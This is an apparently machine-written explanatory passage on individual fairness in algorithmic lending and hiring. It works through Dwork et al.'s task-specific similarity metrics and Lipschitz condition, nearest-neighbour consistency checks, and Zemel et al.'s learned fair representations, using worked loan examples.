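# Who counts as similar: nearest neighbours and task-specific metrics in individual fairness

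## Treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for a given task receive similar treatment in it. Computer scientists use the term for programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. The idea is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* places it under the maxim of treating like cases alike, and adds that people who accept the maxim still disagree about which similarities matter. Before a program can apply the requirement, someone has to specify how similar any two applicants are.

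*Identifying Reasons for Bias* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2024) gives an example with six people from a well-known set of US census records.

| Person | Job type | Education | Race | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Local government | Bachelors | Black | Refused |
| B | Private | Bachelors | White | Accepted |
| C | Local government | HS-grad | White | Accepted |
| D | Local government | Bachelors | White | Accepted |
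| E | Private | Masters | White | Accepted |
| F | Local government | Masters | White | Accepted |

"HS-grad" means that a person finished high school and has no further qualification. In the original, the program predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year, and "accepted" means it predicts that they do. The example is easier to picture with a lender who accepts anyone predicted to earn more than that.

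Whether the lender wronged A depends on who counts as similar to A. A and D have the same type of employer and the same degree, so if only job type and education matter for the loan, they are identical applicants who got opposite results. Even C, who has less schooling than A, got a loan. But if race counts as a large difference, nobody in the table resembles A, and A cannot claim that a similar applicant was treated better, even though the rows and the decisions are the same.

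The lender can also reply that A and D differ in something the table leaves out. The census records hold fourteen attributes and the table only three, so D may, for example, work twice as many hours as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case, in which a lender turns down a Black applicant and accepts a white one because the Black applicant's income is lower. More data would not settle whether these two applicants are alike. Their incomes may make them different, or a lower income may be part of what it is to be Black in that society, in which case they are alike after all.

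Waller and colleagues designed their method to find which of A's attributes best explains the refusal. Each attribute starts with a weight of 1 and loses weight when accepted people differ from A on it, so the lowest final weight indicates the most likely reason. Race ends at 0.29, education at 0.39 and job type at 0.48. The calculation assumes that B to F are the right people to compare A with.

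### Two papers and their vocabulary

Much of the later work goes back to two papers. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) expressed the maxim mathematically. They assume a distance between people made for the task at hand, and allow two people's chances of an outcome to differ by no more than that distance (the Lipschitz condition). In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) thought it might be unrealistic to take such a distance as given. Their program learns a recoding of people's data that hides who belongs to the protected group, and they check its decisions with a consistency score, which compares each person's result with those of their nearest neighbours in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel worked on both papers.

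In this literature, a classifier is a rule that takes what a lender or employer knows about a person and returns an outcome. Dwork and colleagues allow the rule to be random, so it assigns each person a probability of each outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance of a loan and a 30 per cent chance of a refusal. The classifier in the table is the simple case where every probability is 0 or 1. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not discriminate, and the people who share it form a protected group.

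A distance is a number that measures how different two people are. Dwork and colleagues require only that it is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 between a person and themselves. Two different people can also be at distance 0, which means that they have no relevant difference. Waller and colleagues count the attributes on which two people differ. By that count, D is at distance 1 from A; B, C and F are at distance 2; and E, who differs from A on every attribute, is at distance 3. If the count excludes race, all five distances fall by 1, which puts D at distance 0.

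Counting mismatches gives every attribute the same importance, which is wrong for most purposes. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on medical prognosis, gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one. Their records look quite different, but their risk of a stroke may be about the same. A doctor predicting strokes should therefore treat them as similar, while an insurer pricing a pension should not. A task-specific metric is a distance designed for one such decision.

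A person's k nearest neighbours are the k people in the dataset closest to that person. Whoever runs the check picks k beforehand. If distance is the number of mismatched attributes, A's only neighbour with k = 1 is D. With k = 2, B, C and F tie for second place, and Waller and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily. The procedure always returns k people, however far away they are, so with k = 5 everyone else in the table is A's neighbour, including E, who differs from A on all three attributes.

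### Why equal rates are not enough

A different approach to fairness compares groups. Statistical parity, the form of group fairness in both papers, requires each outcome to occur at the same rate in every group. For example, a bank that lends to 30 per cent of its white applicants should lend to 30 per cent of its Black applicants. The six-person table fails this test by the largest possible gap, with acceptance rates of 0 and 100 per cent, but one of the groups has only one member, which is too small a sample to show much.

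Parity can be checked by counting outcomes in each group, without measuring the distance between individuals. It also catches a lender who ignores race but relies on a proxy for it, such as an applicant's neighbourhood. Dwork and colleagues point out that when parity holds exactly, a person's outcome reveals nothing about their group. But they also describe three situations in which the rates are equal and the treatment of individuals is blatantly unfair.

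The best-known example of unfairness under statistical parity is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants from a protected group and 900 others, and interviews a tenth of each. It picks the 90 best of the 900 but the ten least qualified of the 100, expecting them to fail. This satisfies parity, and the firm can later cite the failures as evidence that interviewing people from the group is a waste of time. The firm need not be malicious, since choosing the ten at random and the 90 with care would also give the group a bad record. Dwork and colleagues, citing a private communication from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, say that a variant of this apparently happens in real hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, but nobody checks as carefully whether the best minority candidates were invited.

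Individual fairness rules this out, as long as the distance puts equally qualified people close together regardless of group. The strong minority candidate who got no interview is then close to a strong majority candidate who got one, so the firm has treated similar people differently.

Subset targeting exploits the fact that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, while choosing members of the protected group who probably want the product and outsiders who almost certainly do not. Suppose it reaches 100 people in each group, and 50 of the protected group click but only one of the outsiders does. Then 50 of the 51 clicks come from the protected group, so a click is a good test of membership. Dwork and colleagues also describe a more troubling case, in which an advertiser wants to reach people with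 AIDS under a rule that requires parity for people who are HIV-positive. It can obey the rule by showing the advertisement to those with AIDS and leaving out enough other HIV-positive people that the group as a whole sees it at the same rate as everyone else.

The remaining case involves no bad intent. In a minority community, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while everywhere else the pattern is reversed. An organisation that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among economics students. It may well recruit at equal rates from both groups, but it will still select the less talented members of the minority. This mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so a rule against considering it would not help.

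Dwork and colleagues devote part of their paper to guaranteeing parity while still treating similar people as similarly as possible, and Zemel and colleagues aim for both from the start. Individual fairness may not be enough by itself. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, disputes that it is the correct definition of fairness, partly because deciding which features are relevant already requires a moral judgement.

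### The datasets

The six people come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), an extract from the 1994 US census with 14 attributes for each of 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The same repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes, most of them categories such as the purpose of the loan, and labels each customer a good or bad credit risk. Zemel and colleagues use both datasets, with sex as the protected attribute in *Adult* and age in *German Credit*.

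Neither dataset is much of a guide to lending today. The German records date from the 1970s, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for *South German Credit* (2019), a later, corrected edition. The Adult records include incomes but no decisions. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists both among the three most used datasets in the field and recommends scepticism about sweeping real-world claims based on them.

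The Adult records show why statistical parity and accuracy can conflict. The preprint of *Identifying Reasons for Bias* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) tabulates the 45,222 records with no missing values. About 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women earn more than $50,000, as do 26 per cent of the white people and 13 per cent of the Black people. A classifier that predicted every income correctly would therefore violate statistical parity, with a gap of 20 percentage points between men and women.

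### Nearest neighbours against context

In the published version, Waller and colleagues contrast how the two founding papers define similarity. Zemel and colleagues proposed k nearest neighbours, whereas Dwork and colleagues proposed "context-specific similarity definitions whereby certain attributes are considered more important". On this reading, the two rival ways to find A's peers are to look up whoever is nearest in the data and to ask first what matters for a loan.

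The contrast needs testing, because finding nearest neighbours requires a distance. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) both define the k nearest neighbours relative to a given metric, without specifying which one. The metric could be a plain count of mismatches, or it could be a distance in which education counts three times as much as job type and race does not count at all. In the second case, the nearest neighbours would be context-specific too. Waller and colleagues, who draw the contrast, themselves describe the measure of Zemel and colleagues as one in which similarity depends on the context of the application. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) compare each prediction with a weighted average of those around it, and they likewise warn that methods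 of this family depend critically on the underlying similarity structure.

In an experiment in the preprint, Waller and colleagues gave everyone in their Adult test data an extra attribute, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and used a classifier that considered only this attribute and refused everyone with a 0. Every refusal was therefore arbitrary. Yet for 43.6 per cent of the people it refused, the classifier had also refused all five nearest neighbours, so comparing them with their neighbours failed to detect the arbitrary treatment. Five neighbours picked without regard to the extra attribute would all have a 0 only about 3 per cent of the time. The extra attribute itself probably counted towards the distance, so people with a 0 tended to be one another's neighbours. The undetected share fell to 23.2 per cent with ten neighbours and to 14.7 per cent with fifteen.

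The same thing can happen to A if race replaces the random attribute. In a full dataset, A's nearest neighbours will tend to be other Black applicants if the distance includes race. If the lender has refused them too, A's refusal looks perfectly consistent.

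## Dwork et al.: a similarity metric for each task

Dwork and colleagues propose a rule that applies to every pair of people, so it covers A and D even if D is not among A's nearest neighbours. The distance between two people comes from outside the lender's records.

### The condition

The framework starts with a set V of people to classify and a set A of possible outcomes, which in the simplest case are refusal and acceptance. The classifier M gives each person x a probability for each outcome. These odds are written Mx, and the lender draws x's actual result from them at random. For two people x and y, d(x, y) is the distance between them, and D(Mx, My) measures how different their odds are. (The set A and the measure D have nothing to do with applicants A and D.) The classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of people x and y,

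D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Two people at distance 0 must therefore have identical odds, and the odds may differ more as the distance grows. The condition only sets an upper limit on this difference, so it allows very different people to be treated differently but doesn't require it.

In symbols, the three demands on d are d(x, y) ≥ 0, d(x, y) = d(y, x) and d(x, x) = 0. Räz (2023) points out in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that this makes d strictly a pseudo-metric, since in a true metric only identical points are at distance 0. The usual definition also includes the triangle inequality: the distance from x to z is never greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. De Raaij (2026) adds this condition in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes.

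Leaving out the triangle inequality has a limited effect. Suppose x and y are at distance 0.1, y and z are at distance 0.1, and someone sets the distance between x and z at 0.5. The lender must keep the acceptance chances of x and z each within 0.1 of y's, so they can differ by at most 0.2, even though a distance of 0.5 would otherwise allow a larger difference.

### Why the classifier has to be random

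Most lenders use a cutoff. According to de Raaij, a common one for prime-rate loans in the United States is a FICO credit score of 620, on a scale from 300 to 850. Applicants with scores of 619 and 620 are almost the same but get opposite results, so the cutoff violates the condition under any sensible distance.

The problem is general. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a set of Duke University lecture slides, includes a short proof that if all distances are below 1, a classifier without randomness can satisfy the condition only by giving everyone the same result. If it accepts one person and refuses another, their probabilities of acceptance differ by 1, which exceeds every distance.

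With random decisions, the lender can raise the probability of a loan gradually as credit scores rise. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their credit scores divided by 550, the length of the scale. Under the steepest rule the condition allows, the probability then rises evenly from 0 at a score of 300 to 1 at 850, and is 0.58 at 620. If the distance is instead the difference divided by 100, with a maximum of 1, the lender can refuse everyone below 570, accept everyone above 670, and use a lottery only for those in between. The ranking of applicants is the same in both cases, but the scale of the distance determines how sharply a lender may separate good risks from bad ones.

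The drawback is that the condition covers only the odds, so two identical applicants can each have a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, yet only one may be accepted. The Duke University slides describe such a classifier as fair only "ex ante", before the draw. In the six-person example, A's refusal and D's acceptance prove a violation only because the lender's classifier has no randomness. If the lender had used a lottery, the two might have had equal chances.

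### Measuring the gap between two people's odds

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The simpler is total variation distance, also called statistical distance. It adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the sum:

D(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over outcomes a of |P(a) − Q(a)|

With two outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference between the two acceptance chances. If one applicant has a 70 per cent chance of a loan and another has 50 per cent, their acceptance and refusal chances each differ by 0.2, and half the sum of those differences is 0.2. With more outcomes, the distance is the largest difference in probability for any set of outcomes. In an example from de Raaij's notes, one user has probabilities of 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69 for three outcomes and another has 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69, so the distance between them is 0.01.

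Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the condition doesn't limit how differently two people at distance 1 or more are treated. A plain count of mismatched attributes is therefore useless as d. Anyone who differed from A on even one attribute would be at least 1 away, and the condition would limit differences in treatment only between A and people with an identical record. Whoever builds the metric has to scale it so that similar people are close to 0 and very dissimilar people are close to 1. Dwork and colleagues call this requirement a weakness of total variation distance.

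The alternative is a relative measure, which compares probabilities by their ratio. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the larger probability divided by the smaller, and the distance is the largest of these values. The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. If one person has a 1 per cent chance of seeing an advertisement for a good credit card and another has a 2 per cent chance, the total variation distance is only 0.01, the same as between 50 and 51 per cent. The relative measure gives 0.69 for the first pair, where one chance is double the other, and 0.02 for the second.

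The relative measure has no upper limit, so the metric doesn't need to be capped at 1. Two people are similar if the distance between them is well below 1, while a distance well above 1 constrains the classifier only weakly. At distance 3, one person's chance of an outcome can be about twenty times the other's. At short distances, the relative measure is stricter than total variation. If an applicant has a 50 per cent chance of a loan, someone at distance 0.2 may have anything from 30 to 70 per cent under total variation, but only from about 41 to 59 per cent under the relative measure. Any classifier that satisfies the condition under the relative measure also satisfies it under total variation with the same d.

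The relative measure also never allows a lender to be certain to refuse one person and certain to accept another, since the ratio between their probabilities is then infinite. A lender using this measure must give everyone at least a small chance of any outcome that anyone else can get.

This version of the condition generalises differential privacy, a method for answering questions about a database without revealing whether any particular person is in it. Differential privacy compares whole databases, and the distance between two of them is the number of records on which they differ, multiplied by a constant. If two databases differ in one record, each possible answer to a query must be nearly as likely for one as for the other. Dwork and colleagues replaced the databases with people and the count of differing records with a task-specific metric.

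### The lender's best fair classifier

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for any given metric. A classifier that treats everyone identically always satisfies it, because the left-hand side is then 0 for every pair. A lender could therefore refuse all applicants, accept them all, or give each a 30 per cent chance. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, defend this feature with the example of a university that gives no student an interview, which makes nobody happy but does not discriminate.

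A lender wants something more useful, so Dwork and colleagues let the vendor, their name for the business that wants people classified, state a loss for every combination of person and outcome. The problem is then to find the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. With two outcomes, the unknowns are the acceptance chances p(x), one for each person, and the problem is:

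- minimise the average over all x of p(x) × (loss from accepting x) + (1 − p(x)) × (loss from refusing x)
- subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y, and 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 for every x

The condition applies in both directions, so it limits the absolute difference between p(x) and p(y). The loss and the limits are both linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It is still a linear program with more than two outcomes or with the relative measure.

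The smallest nontrivial case has two applicants at distance 0.2 from each other. The vendor expects the first to default and the second to repay, so it loses 1 by accepting the first and 1 by refusing the second. Its total expected loss is the first applicant's chance of acceptance plus the second's chance of refusal.

| First applicant's chance | Second applicant's chance | Expected loss | Satisfies the condition |
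|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |

The vendor would like to refuse the first applicant and accept the second, which would bring its loss to zero, but the condition limits the gap between their chances of acceptance to 0.2. Each 0.1 of gap in the second applicant's favour reduces the loss by 0.1, so the least possible loss is 0.8. The vendor reaches it whenever the second applicant's chance is exactly 0.2 higher than the first's.

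The choice between these solutions matters a great deal to the applicants, since the second applicant's chance of a loan is 20 per cent in one and 100 per cent in another. All of the solutions satisfy the condition, and the vendor has no reason to prefer one as long as the two losses are equal. If a default costs three times as much as a missed customer, the best solution gives the first applicant no chance and the second 20 per cent. If a missed customer costs three times as much as a default, the best solution gives the first applicant 80 per cent and the second 100 per cent.

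The case also shows what happens when the vendor's predictions conflict with the metric. The vendor thinks that one applicant will default and the other will repay, but a distance of 0.2 means that they are nearly alike for this purpose. The vendor may know something that the metric leaves out, or it may be relying on a prejudice. Either way, it must treat the two applicants similarly, because the condition is a hard constraint that applies however much it increases the vendor's loss.

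The program gets harder to solve as the population grows, though it remains feasible in theory because the number of constraints grows only with the square of the number of people. The people in the Adult dataset already make about 1.2 billion pairs. Dwork and colleagues assume that V contains the real individuals to classify, but a lender also needs an answer for next month's applicants. Including everyone who might conceivably apply would make the program far too large, since 30 yes-or-no attributes already allow more than a billion possible people and each further attribute doubles the number. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending a classifier from a sample to the whole population is an additional challenge.

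### What the condition implies for A and D

In the six-person example, A has no chance of a loan and D is certain of one, so the total variation distance between their odds is 1. Whether this satisfies the condition depends on how far apart A and D are under the task's similarity metric. One simple metric assigns each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and defines the distance between two people as the sum of the weights of the attributes on which they differ. A and D differ only in race, so the distance between them is the weight given to race.

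If education has a weight of 0.75, job type 0.25 and race 0, A and D are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of a loan. If all three attributes have equal weight, the distance is a third, and A must have at least a 67 per cent chance if D is certain of a loan. The decisions in the table satisfy the condition only if race has a weight of 1. The five white applicants are then at distance 0 from one another and must get the same result, which they do. The lender's decisions are individually fair under this metric, but it treats race as the only thing that matters for a loan.

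Dwork and colleagues assume that a metric exists, and do not propose these weights or any others. Weighting attributes is only one way to build a metric. The metric could also be a difference in credit scores, or a table of distances that a panel of experts filled in pair by pair. Waller and colleagues see an emphasis on certain attributes in the proposal, but only some metrics that fit the framework have that emphasis, and the framework's definition does not require it.

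Some metrics that Dwork and colleagues have in mind cannot be built by weighting attributes. In the example of the minority whose most talented students avoid finance, Dwork explained in a Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), that an employer should view a minority student of mathematics as similar to a majority student of finance. These two students differ in both group and subject, so a weighted metric can never place them closer together than two majority students who differ only in subject. But two majority students in different subjects should be far apart, since one is probably more talented than the other. The metric therefore has to treat a student's subject differently depending on their group. Dwork said that this cross-cultural awareness is the "awareness" in the paper's title.

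A metric also does not rank people. If two applicants are at distance 0.75, one may have a much better chance of a loan than the other, but the condition does not determine which. Dwork and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it lets different businesses use the same metric. Given a metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser can aim a product at people with good credit and another can aim a different product at people with poor credit, as long as each treats people with similar credit similarly.

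### When the condition gives equal group rates

The condition limits differences in treatment between individuals, and Dwork and colleagues also worked out how much it limits them between groups. That limit depends on the Earthmover distance (also called the Wasserstein distance) between the groups. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth of the same total weight, spread evenly over its members, the Earthmover distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels under d.

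Under the theorem, which applies to total variation distance, the outcome rates of two groups can differ by at most the Earthmover distance between them. This is the average distance between matched people when the two groups are matched as closely as possible, with people split into fractions where necessary. Within each match, the two people's chances of acceptance differ by at most the distance between them. Averaged over all the matches, the gap between the groups is therefore at most the Earthmover distance.

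If no two people are more than 1 apart, the bound is exact, meaning that some classifier that satisfies the condition produces a gap of that size. Dwork and colleagues prove this by writing the search for the most unequal classifier as a linear program. Its dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, finds the least work needed to move the earth. For the relative measure, they prove only the upper bound and leave an exact answer as an open question.

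In the six-person example, suppose education has a weight of 0.75, job type 0.25 and race 0. The distances from A, the only Black applicant, are then 0.25 to B, 0.75 to C, 0 to D, 1 to E and 0.75 to F. The earthmover distance between the two groups is the average of these, 0.55, because all the earth on A has to be spread evenly over the five white applicants. Under this metric, the lender's acceptance rates for the two groups can therefore differ by at most 55 percentage points. A lender can reach that gap by refusing A and giving each of the others a chance of acceptance equal to their distance from A, which means refusing D as well.

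As *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) states the result, individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the distance between the groups is small. When the groups are far apart, a particular classifier may still produce equal rates, for example by treating everyone identically, but individual fairness no longer guarantees it.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a loan offer. The metric, which reflects something like credit scores, divides the population into two clusters. People in the same cluster are very close to each other and very far from everyone in the other cluster. The minority makes up a tenth of the population. Out of 1,000 people, the numbers are:

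| | Worse credit | Better credit |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (100 people) | 90 | 10 |
| Majority (900 people) | 90 | 810 |

To simplify, suppose the clusters are exactly 1 apart, with no distance between people in the same cluster. Nine tenths of the minority and one tenth of the majority are in the worse cluster, so 0.8 of the minority's earth has to move a distance of 1, and the Earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender can produce a gap this large and still satisfy the condition by offering good terms to everyone in the better cluster and bad terms to everyone else. Then 10 per cent of the minority and 90 per cent of the majority get good terms. If the clusters were only 0.5 apart, the largest possible gap would be 0.4.

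Dwork and colleagues warn that a lender could use a gap of 80 points to drive away minority customers, even though the gap may seem acceptable because people who are more likely to repay get better terms. A lender that dislikes the minority can replace the offer to the worse cluster with a hostile message. It would lose 90 of its 100 potential minority customers but only 90 of the 900 in the majority, and it would still satisfy the condition because it treats everyone in the worse cluster alike.

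Requiring equal rates as well as the condition causes a different problem. Most of the minority would have to get the terms that most of the majority gets, and so would the 90 majority members with worse credit, because they are at distance 0 from the minority members in their cluster. In the extreme case where the whole minority is in the worse cluster, Dwork and colleagues find that only trivial solutions remain, such as the same lottery for everyone. These are fair, but they ignore the lender's losses.

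Their solution is to require equal rates, keep the condition within each group, and relax it between the groups. The method first matches each minority member to a random majority member, with probabilities that minimise the total distance while spreading the minority evenly over the majority. It then finds the best fair classifier for the majority alone and gives each minority member the same treatment as their match. In the loan example, the 10 minority members with better credit match people in their own cluster. The other 90 each have an 8 in 9 chance of matching someone with better credit. If the lender gives good terms to the majority's better cluster and bad terms to its worse one, 90 per cent of each group gets good terms.

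The 90 majority members with worse credit are certain to get bad terms, while minority members at distance 0 from them have an 8 in 9 chance of good terms. Dwork and colleagues accept this disparity as inherent in preferential treatment, and suggest that such treatment makes most sense where distances between members of different groups are less reliable than distances within a group. A regulator could also adjust the metric to bring the groups closer, as some affirmative action does.

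The method still protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately picks weak minority candidates. The method keeps the total distance small, so it tends to match strong members of the minority with strong members of the majority. A rule that required equal rates without the comparison between groups would not provide this protection.

### Who sets the metric

A lender that chose its own metric d could justify almost anything. According to slides from Duke University, every classifier is fair under some distance. Räz describes the two extremes. If the metric puts every pair of different people at distance 1, and the data are detailed enough to tell everyone apart, any classifier satisfies the condition. If the metric puts everyone at distance 0, only classifiers that treat everyone identically satisfy it.

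Dwork and colleagues therefore take the choice away from the vendor. They expect a regulator would typically impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Ideally, the metric captures who is truly similar for the task. Where nobody knows this, it should be the best approximation society can agree on. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they assume the metric is public and open to discussion and continual refinement. The mathematics works the same way whether or not the metric is right.

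They also separate the vendor from the party that holds the data. Their example, from a 2010 Wall Street Journal report, is x+1, a company that tracked people's browsing and shopping online. It assigned each visitor to one of 66 groups. Members of one group, "White Picket Fences", were aged 25 to 44 and had children, some college education and a median household income of just over $50,000. Capital One used a visitor's group to decide which credit card to show. The worry was that Capital One might steer minorities towards worse offers, which is illegal.

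In the framework, x+1 is the data owner and Capital One is the vendor. The data owner is trusted and does the classifying. The vendor can express its preferences through the loss function but receives only the category the data owner assigns. Slides for a talk on the paper by Dwork and colleagues describe the vendor as "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable".

This arrangement preserves the condition because two people with similar odds of landing in each category also have similar odds of seeing each card, whatever rule the vendor uses to choose cards, as long as the rule depends only on the category. The guarantee no longer holds if the vendor learns more about the person, for instance from a name and address on the application form.

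It matters that the vendor receives the random result and not the probability behind it. Räz warns that applying a threshold to scores that satisfy the condition can produce a decision rule that violates it. If two loan applicants have acceptance probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the data owner draws the results, they are treated almost the same. If the vendor instead sees the probabilities and accepts everyone above 0.5, the first applicant is certain to be refused and the second is certain to get a loan.

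With a suitable metric, the condition blocks several forms of discrimination. One is redlining, in which a lender refuses people from certain neighbourhoods because most residents are poor or belong to a minority. If the metric ignores neighbourhood, two people who differ only in their address are at distance 0 and must have the same odds of getting a loan. Another is what Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism, in which a bank that has refused a minority applicant also refuses one excellent majority applicant as proof that it does not discriminate. The condition rules this out because the excellent applicant is similar to others whom the bank accepts.

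The same metric can be used to test a classifier that somebody else built. An auditor who knows the odds the classifier assigns can check them against the metric for each pair of people, even if the metric uses information the classifier never had.

### Whether anyone could agree on one

Dwork and colleagues admit that one of the most challenging parts of their proposal is justifying the assumption that a metric is available. Their main argument is that organisations already use metrics. Lenders use credit scores, some colleges combine test scores with grades, and advertisers assume that people who buy one product resemble people who buy another. The AALIM project used heart sounds, ultrasound videos and physicians' reports to find cardiology patients similar to the one a doctor was treating, so that the doctor could see what others had concluded about those patients. In their talk slides,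 Dwork and colleagues describe financial and insurance risk metrics as already widely used, "though secret". On this view, the most urgent change is to publish them.

The reply is only partly convincing. A credit score measures how likely someone is to repay, which may be most of what a lender needs, but using it as d assumes that it is equally accurate for everyone. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that AALIM did not produce the kind of distance the framework requires. Publishing a metric allows people to debate it but does not resolve their disagreements.

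In 2016, Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she did not think humans could agree on who should be treated similarly to whom, and that she had no idea how to get a good answer from machine learning. A metric for college admissions has to compare applicants who may be very different people but about equally desirable as students. The metric also has to change with the task. Advertisers of hair products can reasonably distinguish between people in ways that would be illegal for advertisers of financial products. Dwork did not expect the first version of any metric to be right. She proposed "sunshine", which meant publishing the metric and giving people the right to argue about it and influence how it changes.

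Regulators have not taken up the role that Dwork and colleagues gave them, at least in French finance. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) find individual fairness appealing in theory and close to the legal idea that people in comparable situations deserve equal treatment. For example, they suggest that two loan applicants with the same objective risk of default should get similar credit scores. But they think that similarity cannot always be measured objectively, especially when sensitive attributes are involved, and that the approach assumes the data represent reality fairly. They therefore restrict the paper to group measures. The paper does not state the supervisor's official position, but it was written for consultation with banks and insurers, which had told the supervisor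 they wanted clearer guidance on fairness.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) also attributes the limited use of individual fairness, even in fields such as personalised medicine where guarantees for individuals matter most, to the difficulty of obtaining a metric. Without further context, turning an informal sense of who is similar into a precise distance is an ill-posed mathematical problem, because the data alone do not determine the answer.

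## Zemel et al.: learned representations and the nearest-neighbour score

Zemel and colleagues tried to learn at least part of the metric from the data. They objected that Dwork and colleagues' framework takes the distance as given, which partly replaces the problem of fair classification with the problem of finding a fair distance. They also objected that its linear program gives no outcome probabilities for people who apply later.

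Their method, Learned Fair Representations (LFR), learns from past records how to recode the data of anyone with the same kind of record. It also learns how much each attribute counts when people are compared, which Zemel and colleagues call only a step towards doing without a distance measure supplied in advance. They keep the earlier division of labour, in which an impartial party recodes people's data and a vendor bases its decisions on the result. The paper won the 2023 *Test-of-Time Award* at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers said it had introduced a broader community to group and individual fairness.

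### From records to prototypes

LFR replaces each person's record with a list of probabilities, one for each of K prototypes. A prototype is an imaginary person with a value for every attribute, and training sets those values. According to *Learning Fair Representation*, a set of University of Waterloo slides, Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes and found that more prototypes made the predictions more accurate but less fair.

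The closer a person is to a prototype, the higher that prototype's probability. If d(x, v_k) is the distance from person x to prototype v_k, the probability is

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / the sum over all prototypes j of exp(−d(x, v_j))

This formula, called the softmax, turns any list of distances into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each prototype also has its own chance of acceptance, w_k, between 0 and 1. A person's predicted chance, written ŷ, is the average of these chances, weighted by the person's probabilities:

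ŷ = the sum over all prototypes k of P(k | x) × w_k

Suppose a lender's records contain only years of schooling, and the model has two prototypes, one with 12 years and a 20 per cent chance of a loan, the other with 16 years and a 70 per cent chance. The distance is the squared difference in years multiplied by a weight, here 1/8, so an applicant with 13 years is at distance 0.125 from the 12-year prototype and 1.125 from the 16-year prototype. The softmax assigns the applicant to these prototypes with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the applicant's chance of a loan is 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.7, or about 33 per cent.

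| Years of schooling | Probability of the 12-year prototype (weight 1/8) | Chance of a loan (weight 1/8) | Chance of a loan (weight 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.88 | 26% | 20% |
| 13 | 0.73 | 33% | 20% |
| 14 | 0.50 | 45% | 45% |
| 15 | 0.27 | 57% | 70% |
| 16 | 0.12 | 64% | 70% |

With the smaller weight, the chance of a loan rises gradually with schooling, much as it would under the Lipschitz condition. With a weight ten times as large, it jumps from 20 to 70 per cent between 13 and 15 years of schooling. In LFR, the steepness of this rise depends on the weights learned in training.

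Real records have many attributes, and each has its own weight:

d(x, v) = the sum over all attributes i of α_i × (x_i − v_i)²

LFR learns the weights α_i in the metric. Zemel and colleagues call the result a restricted form of distance function because it has only one number for each attribute. If one set of weights applied to everyone and race had a weight of 0, A and D from the six-person example would have the same probabilities and the same chance of a loan. However, the final form of LFR has separate weights for the protected group and for everyone else.

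These formulas need only a person's record and group, so they also work for someone who applies after training has finished, which answers the complaint about unseen people. The method only partly answers the complaint about the distance, because it learns the distance from the data, while Dwork and colleagues wanted a regulator or the public to decide it.

### What the training optimises

The program adjusts the prototypes, the attribute weights and the acceptance chances to make the following total as small as possible:

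L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

L_z measures how differently the two groups are spread over the prototypes, L_x measures how much information the recoding loses, and L_y measures prediction error. The researchers choose the constants A_z, A_x and A_y to balance these three terms.

The parity term, L_z, is the sum over prototypes of the absolute difference between the prototype's average probability in the protected group and its average probability among everyone else. Suppose half of the protected group has 12 years of schooling and half has 14, while half of the others have 14 and half have 16. With a weight of 1/8, the average probability of the 12-year prototype is 0.69 in the protected group and 0.31 among the others. The difference is 0.38, and it is the same for the 16-year prototype, so L_z is 0.76. The average chance of a loan is 35 per cent in the protected group and 55 per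 cent outside it.

The program could remove this gap by reducing the weight on schooling to 0. Everyone would then have equal probabilities for the two prototypes and a 45 per cent chance of a loan. L_z would be 0, but the recoding would no longer contain any information.

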